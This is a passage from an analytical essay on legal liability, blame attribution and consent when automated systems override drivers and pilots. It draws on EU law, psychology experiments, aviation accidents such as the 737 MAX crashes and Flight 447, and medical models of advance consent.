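The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985. It lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer for injury or damage caused by a defective product, without proving that the company was careless. Several of its changes matter for automated vehicles:

- **Software** counts as a product, so an injured person can claim against the developer of a driving system as well as the carmaker.
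- **Updates** no longer fall outside a manufacturer's liability because they came after the sale. It can be liable for a bad update, or for failing to provide one that safety required.
- **Evidence** may have to come from the company. If it refuses a court's order to disclose what it has, the court will presume that the product was defective.
- **Complexity** can lighten the burden of proof. When the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that one was likely.

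The last two changes would help someone like the Honda owners whose dealers could not reproduce the false braking, or a driver who says that a transition demand never sounded. Under both the old directive and the new one, a driver's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured bystander, although the manufacturer may recover some of the money from that driver. In Europe, a victim in Benavides Leon's position could therefore claim all of her compensation from the manufacturer if the car was defective.

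The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so a driver cannot use it to recover a fine she received because the car misread a sign. Cars sold before 9 December generally stay under the old rules, and they will make up most of the traffic for years.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, including by stopping them with a button or something similar. It does not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, because the Act largely exempts products already covered by certain European safety laws. When the European Commission writes new technical rules for AI safety components in those vehicles, it must take the Act's requirements into account, but it has some freedom over how to do so.

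Many systems that override pilots would fall outside Article 14 anyway, because the Act does not treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, as MCAS almost certainly did.

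## Whom people blame when a person and a machine share control

The law sets out who can be liable for a crash, but in American courts a jury often decides how to divide the fault, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and the car's driver. Jurors bring their own ideas about blame, which psychologists study by describing accidents to people and asking how much blame each party deserves.

### When one driver errs and when both do

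*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and six co-authors, 2020) describes cars with two drivers, either of which could be a person or a machine. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver watched and stepped in if the primary driver made an error. A machine acting as secondary driver could override a human driver. When the secondary driver was a person, they supervised the machine, much as a Tesla driver supervises Autopilot.

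A pedestrian died in every story. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

In the first study, 786 Americans recruited online each read one story of each kind. When only the secondary driver erred, participants gave that driver about 64 points more blame than the other driver, and whether the driver at fault was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both drivers erred, participants gave the human about 17 points more blame than the machine.

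This gap arose because people were lenient towards the machine. When both drivers were machines, the average score for a machine was 68. When a machine shared the car with a human, its score fell to 57 as primary driver and 53 as secondary driver, although it had done the same thing. Having the last chance to act changed a driver's score by less than two points.

Four more studies repeated the comparison:

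| Study | People who judged shared control | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | The same mock news articles | 2.6 |

Awad and Levine concluded that juries may let carmakers off too lightly when driver and car have both failed, which would give carmakers too little reason to improve their designs. They compare this with the United States before the 1960s, when people blamed careless drivers for crashes and carmakers largely escaped liability for occupants' injuries. Regulation was needed to make cars safer in a crash, and they suggest that automated cars may need it too.

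The representative sample gives this argument much less support than the first two studies do. Studies 4 and 5 used the same articles, so the gap between the human's and the machine's scores probably fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 because different people took part. In Study 5 the machine scored about 66 and the human about 69. If a jury divided the fault in proportion to those scores, the human would get 51%. The evidence in a real trial could easily outweigh a bias that small.

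Awad and Levine also predicted that the public would overreact to cars that wrongly override a careful driver, because this was the one kind of shared-control crash in which participants blamed the machine more than the person. MCAS wrongly overrode the 737 MAX pilots in much the same way, but at first the pilots got much of the blame. This is probably because participants knew from the story who had made the mistake, whereas investigators may need months to find out after a real accident.

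### What later studies add

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a steadier effect in an office setting. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that handled bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not reveal which member had caused the mistake. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person.

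Even when participants in the fourth study imagined themselves as the human, they rated their own responsibility higher with an AI teammate (56) than with a human one (45), so they did not use the AI as an excuse. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose its actions. A belief that it lacks a mind did not explain the effect, although Joo reports in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more if they see a human-like mind in it.

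The bank studies do not apply directly to vehicles, because a driver may have two seconds to decide whether to overrule the software, while a loan officer can reread the application first.

People also place some blame on machines. Louis Longin and colleagues asked 940 people to judge a driver who had used either an AI assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* reports that participants held the AI assistant partly responsible for the outcome, even though they said it was only a tool, but did not hold the ordinary instrument responsible. PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools* reports that they were also more willing to credit the AI for avoiding a crash than to blame it for causing one.

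### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known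 about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Her aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330 lost its protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. Another pushed his sidestick forward, but neither could feel what the other was doing. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the correct response, lowering the nose, set it off again. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

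Elish's idea fits Flight 447 less well than it fits the first 737 MAX crash. The Flight 447 pilots flew by hand for about four minutes and could have recovered by keeping the nose down, so they lacked understanding more than control. Elish's argument about certification is more persuasive. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

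Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of seeing the malfunction. The public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiries had implicated the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident.

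Elish worked from press coverage and official reports on a handful of accidents, which cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments give her some support. In a 2022 online study, 250 people considered a partly automated car that suddenly told its driver to take over just before a crash. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but blamed her about ten points more than an attentive one. They blamed her no less if her mind had wandered than if she had been using the car's entertainment system, and did not shift any blame to the manufacturer.

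Those participants may have reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected it to fail. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites similar reasoning about fully automated vehicles, whose occupants were blamed partly because people expected them to foresee harm. But a driver can foresee that a car might fail one day and still be unable to stop it when it does.

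### An off switch that nobody used

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that people blame a human more for an AI's error if she could in theory have taken over, even when she had no time or ability to do so.

In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read about a fully automated car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half learned that the car had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. They condemned the owner more and considered the manufacturer less liable than the other half did. Manual modes had the same effect in stories about a robot surgeon, an AI that read X-rays and an automated investment adviser.

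In another experiment, 454 Americans judged a case in which an automated car had injured a child. If the car had a manual mode, they were more inclined to see the car's user as a cause of the accident and to imagine that she could have prevented it. This held even when they knew that the AI made fewer mistakes than people do.

In the Norwegian experiments, an unused off switch moved some of the blame to the person, but participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the person, with or without a manual mode. This finding qualifies the idea of the crumple zone.

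Some of the extra blame is reasonable if the person had plenty of time to take over, as the King Air crew over Colorado did. It is unfair to a driver whose car swerves without warning. Confusing these cases also benefits manufacturers, who may receive less blame if they fit a switch that almost nobody could use in time.

Removing off switches to spare people blame would be perverse. Ninety-seven Americans in another of these experiments mostly preferred a car with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the automation drove better than they would.

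### Following a robot that had just got lost

Observers may assume that a person who follows a machine's instruction has judged it to be sound. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot's directions in a mock fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a conference room. With some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. Outside the conference room, the robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked exit the volunteers had come in through.

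In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues report that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it perform badly. In smaller trials, people followed it even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. Some people still followed its directions when it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

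The volunteers may have obeyed the experimenters more than the robot, since the experimenters had asked them to follow it at the start. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' alternative explanations, including that the volunteers were being polite, suspected the danger was not real, or believed following the robot was part of the task.

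*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality version that addresses some of these doubts. The robot tells participants that they may go anywhere and leave by any exit. It makes two obvious navigation errors and then, during a simulated shooting, tries to lead them past nearby exits towards the gunman. The paper reports that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in the physical experiments.

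*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found similar deference to a robot's advice when participants had to tell enemies from civilians. The advice was random, and participants knew it could be wrong. About two-thirds still changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024).

The two follow-ups are not independent replications, because Alan Wagner worked on both of them and on the original experiment. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner wrote that he knew of only one human experiment with a physical evacuation robot outside his own group. The robot in that experiment persuaded about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. The set-ups differed, but that is far below 100%.

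Airline pilots seem less obedient than Robinette's volunteers, although they have a legal duty to follow TCAS. They also have more information, such as a view of the other aircraft and a controller's voice. A person in a smoky corridor has little besides the robot to guide her, so her obedience is poor evidence that she weighed its instruction and accepted the risk. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust and legal liability as reasons to build robots that keep out of people's way in an evacuation instead of leading them.

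### Rejecting good advice and following bad advice

In a rough comparison using the statistical model from Awad and Levine's first study, a human secondary driver receives about 85 points of blame for wrongly overruling the machine and swerving off a safe course, and about 76 for letting the machine's fatal error continue. Both scores are high, so a supervisor cannot avoid blame by always deferring to the machine or always intervening.

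The best direct evidence on how people judge someone who accepts or rejects a machine's advice comes from medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting an AI's recommendation of standard treatment than for rejecting it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual treatment gave no similar protection. In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, about 73% of mock jurors sided with a patient whose radiologist had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A pilot who refused a correct TCAS advisory could expect at least as harsh a judgement, because she would also have broken a rule.

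People who receive instructions may see their own responsibility differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with one action could accept it or do nothing. They made the best decisions but felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

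This seems to conflict with the bank studies, in which people took more responsibility when they worked with an AI. The difference may be that the bank employees still had a choice. A pilot instructed by TCAS has almost as little choice as the overseer with one action, so she may feel less responsible too. But the drone study measured only how overseers judged themselves, and observers who know that the pilot could have refused may judge her more harshly.

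### What a court could learn from this

Most participants in these studies read a few paragraphs and answered by moving a slider, whereas a juror hears opposing lawyers, sees evidence and deliberates with up to 11 others before reaching a verdict. The stories also specify facts that jurors usually have to decide, such as whether the car malfunctioned and whether the driver had time to react.

The wording of the question may also affect how people assign fault. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), a South Korean experiment by Cho and colleagues, had 6,200 people divide the fault for simulated crashes. About two-thirds worked with legal terms such as "comparative negligence", and the rest with everyday words about responsibility. If the two groups divide the fault differently, courts should be wary of predictions from studies whose questions mention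 only "blame".

Surveys cannot establish what a particular driver deserved. If most people blame a driver for failing to do something impossible, they are mistaken, and a court should not adopt their view. Evidence about how long people take to regain control is more useful for judging the driver than evidence about how angry other people feel.

Blame experiments are better at identifying facts that sway people when they should not. A judge who knows about the manual-mode effect could tell jurors to count an off switch against a driver only if she knew about it and had time to use it. This instruction might not be enough, since participants in the 2022 study understood that the driver was less able to act and blamed her anyway. Researchers could test it on mock juries before courts use it.

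## How consent to an override could be implied and withdrawn

Not using an off switch shows that a driver consented to an override only if she knew about the switch and had time to use it. The table below applies the four questions to each system. Brackets in the last column mark a judgement about who should be held accountable where no case has settled it.

| System | What starts it | What the person knew or agreed to | How the person can end it | Who answered (or should) |
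|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II instruction | Predicted collision with an aircraft | Training and a legal duty to obey | Refuse, if obeying is unsafe | Skyguide managers, Germany and the makers, after Überlingen |
| Auto GCAS | Predicted crash into the ground | Pilots know the system | Interrupt it or switch it off | (Air Force and maker) |
| Airbus flight limits | Readings near a limit | Crew did not know of the software flaw | No direct way while active | Airbus and a supplier, in a reported settlement |
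| Boeing's patented autopilot | Button, door sensor or radio | Only a pilot who presses the button agrees | Nobody aboard can | (Whoever started it) |
| Simplified flight controls | Always on | Training on the model | Change or stop the flight, not fly by hand | (Mostly the manufacturer) |
| Original MCAS | One angle-of-attack sensor | First crew nothing, second crew part | Trim, then cutout switches | Boeing; no individual convicted |
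| Garmin Autoland | Button, pressure loss, erratic flying or inactivity | Colorado crew knew it was flying | One button | (Crew, operator, Garmin and FAA, by what each knew) |
| Blind-spot steering protection | Unsafe lane change | Volunteers in a simulator | Push harder if soft, no way if hard | No real crash |
| US automatic braking rule | Obstacle ahead | Nothing beyond driving the car | No off switch; overruling depends on the car | (Manufacturer and regulator) |
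| EU speed assistance | Exceeding the limit | On at every start | Press harder or switch off | Driver |
| Court-ordered speed limiter | Limit on its map | Accepted under threat | No way | (State and map supplier, if the map is wrong) |
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | Unfastened belt | Imposed by law | Fasten the belt | Regulator, whose powers Congress cut |
| Alcohol interlock | Failed breath test | Condition of driving again | Pass a later test | (Driver, or maker if faulty) |
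| Impaired-driver detection | Sensor reading | Nothing beyond driving the car | Undecided | (Manufacturer if defective, otherwise a public fund) |
| Self-driving under UN rules | Driver switches it on | A deliberate act | Steer, brake or press a button, with one exception | In British law, the company until a transition demand expires |
| Emergency stop for an ill driver | No response, or a button | Presumed | Steer, or another deliberate act | (Manufacturer, for a false stop) |
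| Tesla Autopilot in Florida | Driver switches it on | He was supposed to watch the road | Brake or steer | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% |
| Uber's test car | Company's test drive | Paid to watch | Take over | Safety driver |

How much people had agreed to an override was only loosely related to how easily they could end it. The crew in the first 737 MAX crash had a working cutout switch for a system they had never heard of. A pilot of an aircraft with simplified controls has trained on it but can never fly it by hand. In several of the road cases, the only sign of agreement is that the person drove.

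*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) recalls an objection to inferring consent from conduct. John Locke held that people consent to a government by living under it. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin replied that this leaves people who object under the same rule as people who agree, which makes the idea of consent empty. For the same reason, driving a car whose automatic braking can't be switched off doesn't show consent to the braking. Conduct can express agreement only if the person could have refused by acting differently, without unreasonable hardship.

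### What makes consent valid

Singh writes about software agents that act for people, not about vehicles, but his criteria carry over well. Seven of them matter most here:

- **Visibility.** Other people can observe the agreement. Pressing Autoland's button is visible, while privately not minding is not.
- **Free will.** Nobody has coerced the person, as a court does when it offers a limiter or a lost licence.
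- **True beliefs.** What she believes about the system is correct and includes the facts that matter.
- **Capacity.** She is mentally fit to decide.
- **Attention.** She actually thinks about what she is agreeing to.
- **No undue power.** Whoever receives her consent does not dominate her.
- **Honesty.** Whoever receives it has not misled her.

A buyer meets most of these criteria when the feature is optional, because she can compare cars, take time to decide and choose whether to pay extra for it. Once the law requires the feature in every new car, buying a new car no longer shows that she wanted it. Her agreement also does not cover her son when he borrows the car, or someone who later buys it from her without going through a dealer.

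An employed pilot usually knows far more than a car buyer, and regular medical checks give some assurance that she is capable of consenting. But she flies what the airline schedules, and she could lose her job for refusing a particular model. Her beliefs about the aircraft are also only as accurate as its manual. It seems more accurate to say that she has accepted a duty than that she has freely consented, and right to demand more candour from the companies that have power over her.

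Renters are unlikely to pay much attention to information about automated systems. Someone who collects an unfamiliar car at an airport late at night is more concerned with finding the headlights than reading about lane keeping. Controls also vary between rented aircraft. Franklin notes that the emergency landing button is on the ceiling in a Cirrus and at the top of the instrument panel in a Piper M600, while in a Daher it is called "Homesafe".

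A passenger's only visible sign of consent is getting into the vehicle. Passengers seldom know which automated systems it has and cannot switch them off, and some are young children. They consent to being carried with reasonable care, but it would be a fiction to say that those on Flight 72 had agreed to an override that threw them against the ceiling.

### Agreeing on a screen

A carmaker might seek the driver's consent before each journey. The car would display its conditions, including when the driver must take over and who is liable, and would drive itself only after she selected "I agree". Pattinson, Chen and Basu (2020), in *Legal issues in automated vehicles*, consider the legal effect of this agreement. In English law it might support a defence called *volenti non fit injuria*, under which a person who knowingly accepts a risk cannot later claim for the harm. The defence requires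 that she understood the nature and extent of the risk, and it does not excuse a defective vehicle.

Pattinson and colleagues doubt that a tap would meet this standard. People often accept online terms without reading them because they want the service, and a driver already sitting in a car she has bought or hired wants to set off. The easier the designers make it to start, the less she is likely to have thought about the risk. Repetition does not help much either. In 2018, passengers on a Southwest Airlines flight struggled to find or use their oxygen masks in an emergency, although they had sat through a safety demonstration on that flight and on every earlier one.

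This is an argument by analogy, because Pattinson and colleagues tested no drivers. They accept that nobody yet knows whether people ignore a car's warnings as readily as they ignore a website's terms, and a warning about losing one's licence might get more attention. They propose training drivers in real automated cars, perhaps leading to a special licence. A project developing such training partly funded their work, so they had some interest in recommending it. But practical training did reduce crashes in Muslim and Itoh's simulator study.

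An automated system can also ask for agreement at the moment of action, instead of before the journey. Under "management by consent", the automation acts only after the pilot approves. Under "management by exception", it can act on its own, and the pilot steps in if she objects. In *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most of the pilots strongly preferred management by consent, chiefly because it kept them in control. But their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short or the workload was high.

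*Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* describes a simulation in which 30 pilots had to approve the automation's proposals. Each flew eight descents with a conflict built in, such as a controller's clearance that the automation had carried out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the action go ahead. A pilot who approves an action she has had no time to check has visibly consented to it without considering it. For fast overrides, it is therefore better to get the pilot's agreement beforehand than to prompt her in the last few seconds.

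### Two models from medicine

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without waiting for her agreement. The usual justification is presumed consent, because she cannot decide, delay would endanger her, and most people in her position would want the treatment. Since she has not agreed to anything, the presumption covers only treatment that cannot wait, and it ends when she can decide for herself. A known refusal, such as a signed card rejecting blood transfusions, defeats it.

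Autoland fits this model when the pilot has passed out, as does a car that stops for an unresponsive driver. The presumption of consent may still be wrong. Singh reports the philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between acting without someone's consent and acting without believing that one has it. Suppose a conscious pilot freezes and does not want Autoland, and its landing injures her. Autoland acted without her consent, but Garmin would not be to blame for presuming it if the company had good reason to treat two minutes of silence as incapacitation. Garmin would be to blame if its engineers knew that silence was a poor sign of incapacitation.

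The other model concerns people who can still speak. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus, or Ulysses in Latin, wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him, however much he begs. Psychiatry applies this idea in Ulysses contracts, also called self-binding directives. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances the directive covers.

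Laws on self-binding mental health directives vary. The Netherlands has had rules for them since 2008, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. In Washington State, people cannot revoke a mental health directive while incapacitated unless its terms allow them to, according to a Washington State Legislature bill analysis. An American model law offers states an optional Ulysses clause, which requires two witnesses to attest that the person understood its risks. Utah's version of the provision, in Utah Code's *Advance mental health care directive* (2025), does not include the clause.

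Many people who have had the illness want this option. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a British survey of 932 people with the condition, 77% of whom endorsed the idea. Of the 565 whose written reasons the researchers analysed, 82% were in favour, and most of those said illness distorted their thinking. But of the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 said their thinking when unwell was valid too. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, so supporters may be overrepresented.

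Disagreement is strongest about people who are still competent. *Consent in flux*, which concerns brain implants, states the usual medical rule that an advance directive does not bind a competent person who has changed her mind. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that Ulysses contracts usually take effect when the patient is probably still legally competent. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* holds that such a contract requires an expected period of impaired judgement, which recipients of animal organs do not have.

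Expected impairment is also a useful test for vehicles. A driver who chose a speed limiter last month but regrets it because she is late has changed her mind, and she should be able to turn it off unless other people's safety justifies keeping it on. But a pilot who is short of oxygen may be unable to make a decision.

Advance consent also has to address any later refusal that it is meant to outlast. Pope, Brodoff and colleagues (2025), in *New VSED Advance Directive*, describe Nora Harris, an Oregon woman whose directive refused artificial feeding but did not mention food by mouth. When she had advanced Alzheimer's disease, her husband asked her care home to stop spoon-feeding her, and a court turned him down. The directive that Pope and colleagues propose covers what carers should do if the patient later seems to want food. A pilot's advance consent would similarly have to cover what happens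 if she presses the disconnect button.

### A scheme in eight steps

The scheme below combines parts of several published schemes, but no law or standard prescribes it as a whole. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) describes a control layer for robots with five modes of human authority. Depending on the mode, a person must approve every action beforehand, must approve only the risky ones, can interrupt the robot at any time, can take direct control of it, or only reviews what it did.

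*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) adds a rule that suits consent well. Control passes from the person to the machine only by mutual agreement, but the person can take it back without the machine's agreement. An override that starts by itself breaks this rule unless the person agreed to it earlier, so the person would have to agree before the journey.

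1. **Notice and default.** The person learns what can start the override, what it will do and how to end it, and she practises ending it. She then chooses a mode, such as approval beforehand for a change of route and interruption at any time for braking. If the law fixes the setting, the notice should tell her so and not call it her choice. The manufacturer answers for wrong information, and the airline, dealer or rental company for failing to pass it on.

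2. **Trigger.** The system acts only on the conditions named in the notice. The harder the override is to end, the more evidence it should need, so a single sensor should never start a hard protection. The manufacturer answers for a defective trigger, and the regulator for the error rate that it accepted.

3. **Announcement.** The system gives its reason and what it is about to do. King Air Magazine describes a good example in Autoland's response to inactivity. If nobody has touched a Garmin control for 20 minutes, a message appears. After another minute it turns amber and a chime sounds, and 30 seconds later it turns red, a chime sounds again and Autoland begins. The announcement should not go beyond the evidence: "no response from pilot" would have been true over Colorado, and "pilot incapacitation" was false. The manufacturer answers for a misleading or inaudible announcement.

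4. **A time to cancel.** This can last no longer than the time left before the override would come too late. Autoland can allow two minutes after an automatic start. Auto GCAS has less than 1.5 seconds, so its pilots must make their real choice before the flight. The system should not shorten the time because a driver rarely cancels. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about software agents, which should respect a user's chosen limits even as they gain autonomy. Whoever set the time answers if it was too short, and the person answers for letting it pass only if she was able to respond.

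5. **The override.** The system does the least that will remove the danger and keeps checking that the danger is real. Checking during an action is difficult. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, the control layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began but detected only 61.3% of the violations that arose during one. The company behind the system answers for what it does, unless the person noticed a failure and had time to correct it.

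6. **Revocation.** One obvious control ends the override at any stage. Any exception must appear in the notice, have a time limit and name someone who can lift it. The manufacturer answers if the control fails, and whoever wrote an exception answers if it blocks a sound decision. The person answers for a cancellation that she made with a clear head.

7. **Return of control.** The system hands back a vehicle that the person can control, which the Ethiopian crew did not have after they used the cutout switches. It also checks that she is ready. The manufacturer answers for a bad handover, and courts should make allowance for her mistakes in the first half-minute.

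8. **Record.** The vehicle stores the trigger, the announcement, what the person pressed and how the system responded, and she can get a copy. If the record is missing, a court should presume against the company that controlled it.

The sixth step is the most contentious. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) would allow no exceptions, because people are always responsible for the outcome and so must always be able to take full control. By the same reasoning, a person should not have to answer for what a system does when it does not let her take control.

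*Guiding, not Driving* (2025), on remote operators who assist driverless cars, accepts exceptions. An operator should be able to overrule a car that is reacting to a shadow, but not to send it into a deep puddle. People are often better than machines at interpreting camera images, which supports this distinction. But the distinction depends on the car being right that there is a puddle.

### A pilot who cancels her own rescue

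Suppose a pilot is alone at 25,000 feet when the cabin loses pressure, and she does not put on her mask. People at that height typically have three to five minutes before they can no longer act usefully, and they may feel well while their judgement fails. Emergency Descent Mode starts. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, by default it turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, after which Autoland takes over. The pilot is puzzled by the turn and presses the autopilot disconnect button.

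A single press also cancels Autoland once it is flying the aircraft, and this pilot has no passengers who could restart it. A designer could make the system accept her cancellation, require a second deliberate action, or reject it.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let i be the probability that a pilot who cancels is impaired. Let a be the chance that an impaired pilot crashes if she gets control, and b the chance that a fit pilot crashes because the system refuses her. A share s of impaired pilots manage the second act anyway, and a share t of fit pilots fail to manage it in time. If the rescue always works for impaired pilots, and fit pilots who get control are always safe, the expected number of crashes per cancellation is:

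- **Honour:** i × a
- **Second act:** i × s × a + (1 − i) × t × b
- **Refuse:** (1 − i) × b

Take a = 0.5, b = 0.05, s = 0.3 and t = 0.05, all of them invented. The number of crashes per 1,000 cancellations would be:

| Share of cancelling pilots who are impaired | Honour | Second act | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 49.8 |
| 10% | 50 | 17.3 | 45 |
| 50% | 250 | 76.3 | 25 |

With these numbers, requiring the second act is best when between about 0.7% and 24% of the pilots who cancel are impaired. Below that range, the system should let pilots cancel without it, and above that range, refusing to let them cancel prevents more crashes.

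The system cannot measure i directly, but it has better evidence than a car has about a driver who may be drunk. It can measure the cabin's air pressure, and a sensor in the mask could show whether the pilot is breathing oxygen. If the cabin pressure is normal, or she has oxygen, the system should obey a cancellation at once. If the air is thin and she is not using the mask, a cancellation is weak evidence of what she would want with a clear head.

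The second act has to test whether the pilot is fit to cancel. Pressing the same button again would test little, because a confused person could do that too. Typing a number from the screen would test attention, but a fit pilot in smoke or turbulence might also fail. Another pilot could confirm the cancellation, which would help unless he was also short of oxygen. *The living will system in mainland China* similarly proposes that patients could authorise another person in advance to revoke a living will for them.

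Refusing a pilot's cancellation outright is defensible only as a Ulysses contract, in which she agrees beforehand to be overruled. Before the flight, she could instruct the system to ignore her cancellation if two independent sensors show thin air and her mask is not supplying oxygen. Unlike the lockout in Boeing's patent, the refusal should last only the few minutes until the aircraft is low enough for her to think clearly. Garmin's default of 15,000 feet is too high for that, since American rules require pilots to use oxygen when the cabin altitude is above 14,000 feet. Where mountains prevent a lower descent, the system could go back to requiring the second act.

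Even then she might be right, because another aircraft may be in the way and Autoland cannot detect it. Flight 72 also showed that a faulty unit can label false data as valid. So the second act seems the best default, with refusal only for pilots who have asked for it. If the system acts on a single press while its own sensor shows thin air, and she crashes, the manufacturer should have to explain why it treated that press as a decision. If the system refuses a pilot who was fit, the manufacturer should answer for that too, even though she agreed to the arrangement.

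### Bystanders, liability and misuse

Singh holds that, ideally, anyone an action might harm should consent to it. But no one can collect consent from everybody on a motorway. Neither the driver behind a braking Honda nor a family living under a flight path has given consent.

A driver's consent can justify only what the machine does to her. Its effects on everyone else are justified only if the override makes them safer overall and someone compensates them when it fails. This also limits what a driver can achieve by withdrawing her consent to a speed limiter, because the danger to pedestrians remains. Lawmakers who therefore forbid drivers from turning the limiter off should stop saying that drivers have consented to it.

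Companies might also use consent to avoid paying compensation. Pattinson and colleagues conclude that a tap on a screen cannot absolve a manufacturer. Better forms of consent would not do so either, because a pilot who agrees to Autoland has not agreed to a faulty altimeter, just as a patient who agrees to an operation has not agreed to careless surgery.

A manufacturer could reply that some harm comes from limits it disclosed, such as Autoland's inability to go around, rather than from a defect. That argument deserves some weight if the person practised with the limit and had a real alternative, but it should not affect what a bystander can claim. A law that adopted the scheme should state that consent permits the override but does not by itself shift liability.

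A pilot like the Germanwings copilot, or a drunk driver with a bypass button, could also misuse a revocation control. But removing the control would expose whoever runs the override to threats or impersonation, as with Boeing's patent. The scheme deals with ordinary misuse by recording it and, where a court has found abuse, by setting a harder limit for that person. It has no good way to stop a suicidal pilot who is alone, calm and able to pass any test of attention.

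### Aircraft with no pilot aboard

In an air taxi without a pilot, nobody aboard may be able to use a revocation control well. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), by Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, describes a hypothetical flight over a dense city in which a thunderstorm blocks the air taxi's route, its communications are failing and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The decision about what to do could fall to the onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control. A passenger could not sensibly make it, and buying a ticket does not show that she agreed to let any particular one of them make it.

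Yi proposes five conditions for letting a machine decide:

- **Authority:** law and operating rules permit it to make this decision.
- **Assurance:** evidence supports confidence in its performance within a defined domain.
- **Auditability:** investigators can reconstruct the decision and any handover.
- **Adaptability:** someone has considered whether the permission still holds when the weather, the data or the software changes.
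- **Answerability:** a person or organisation can explain the decision and put things right.

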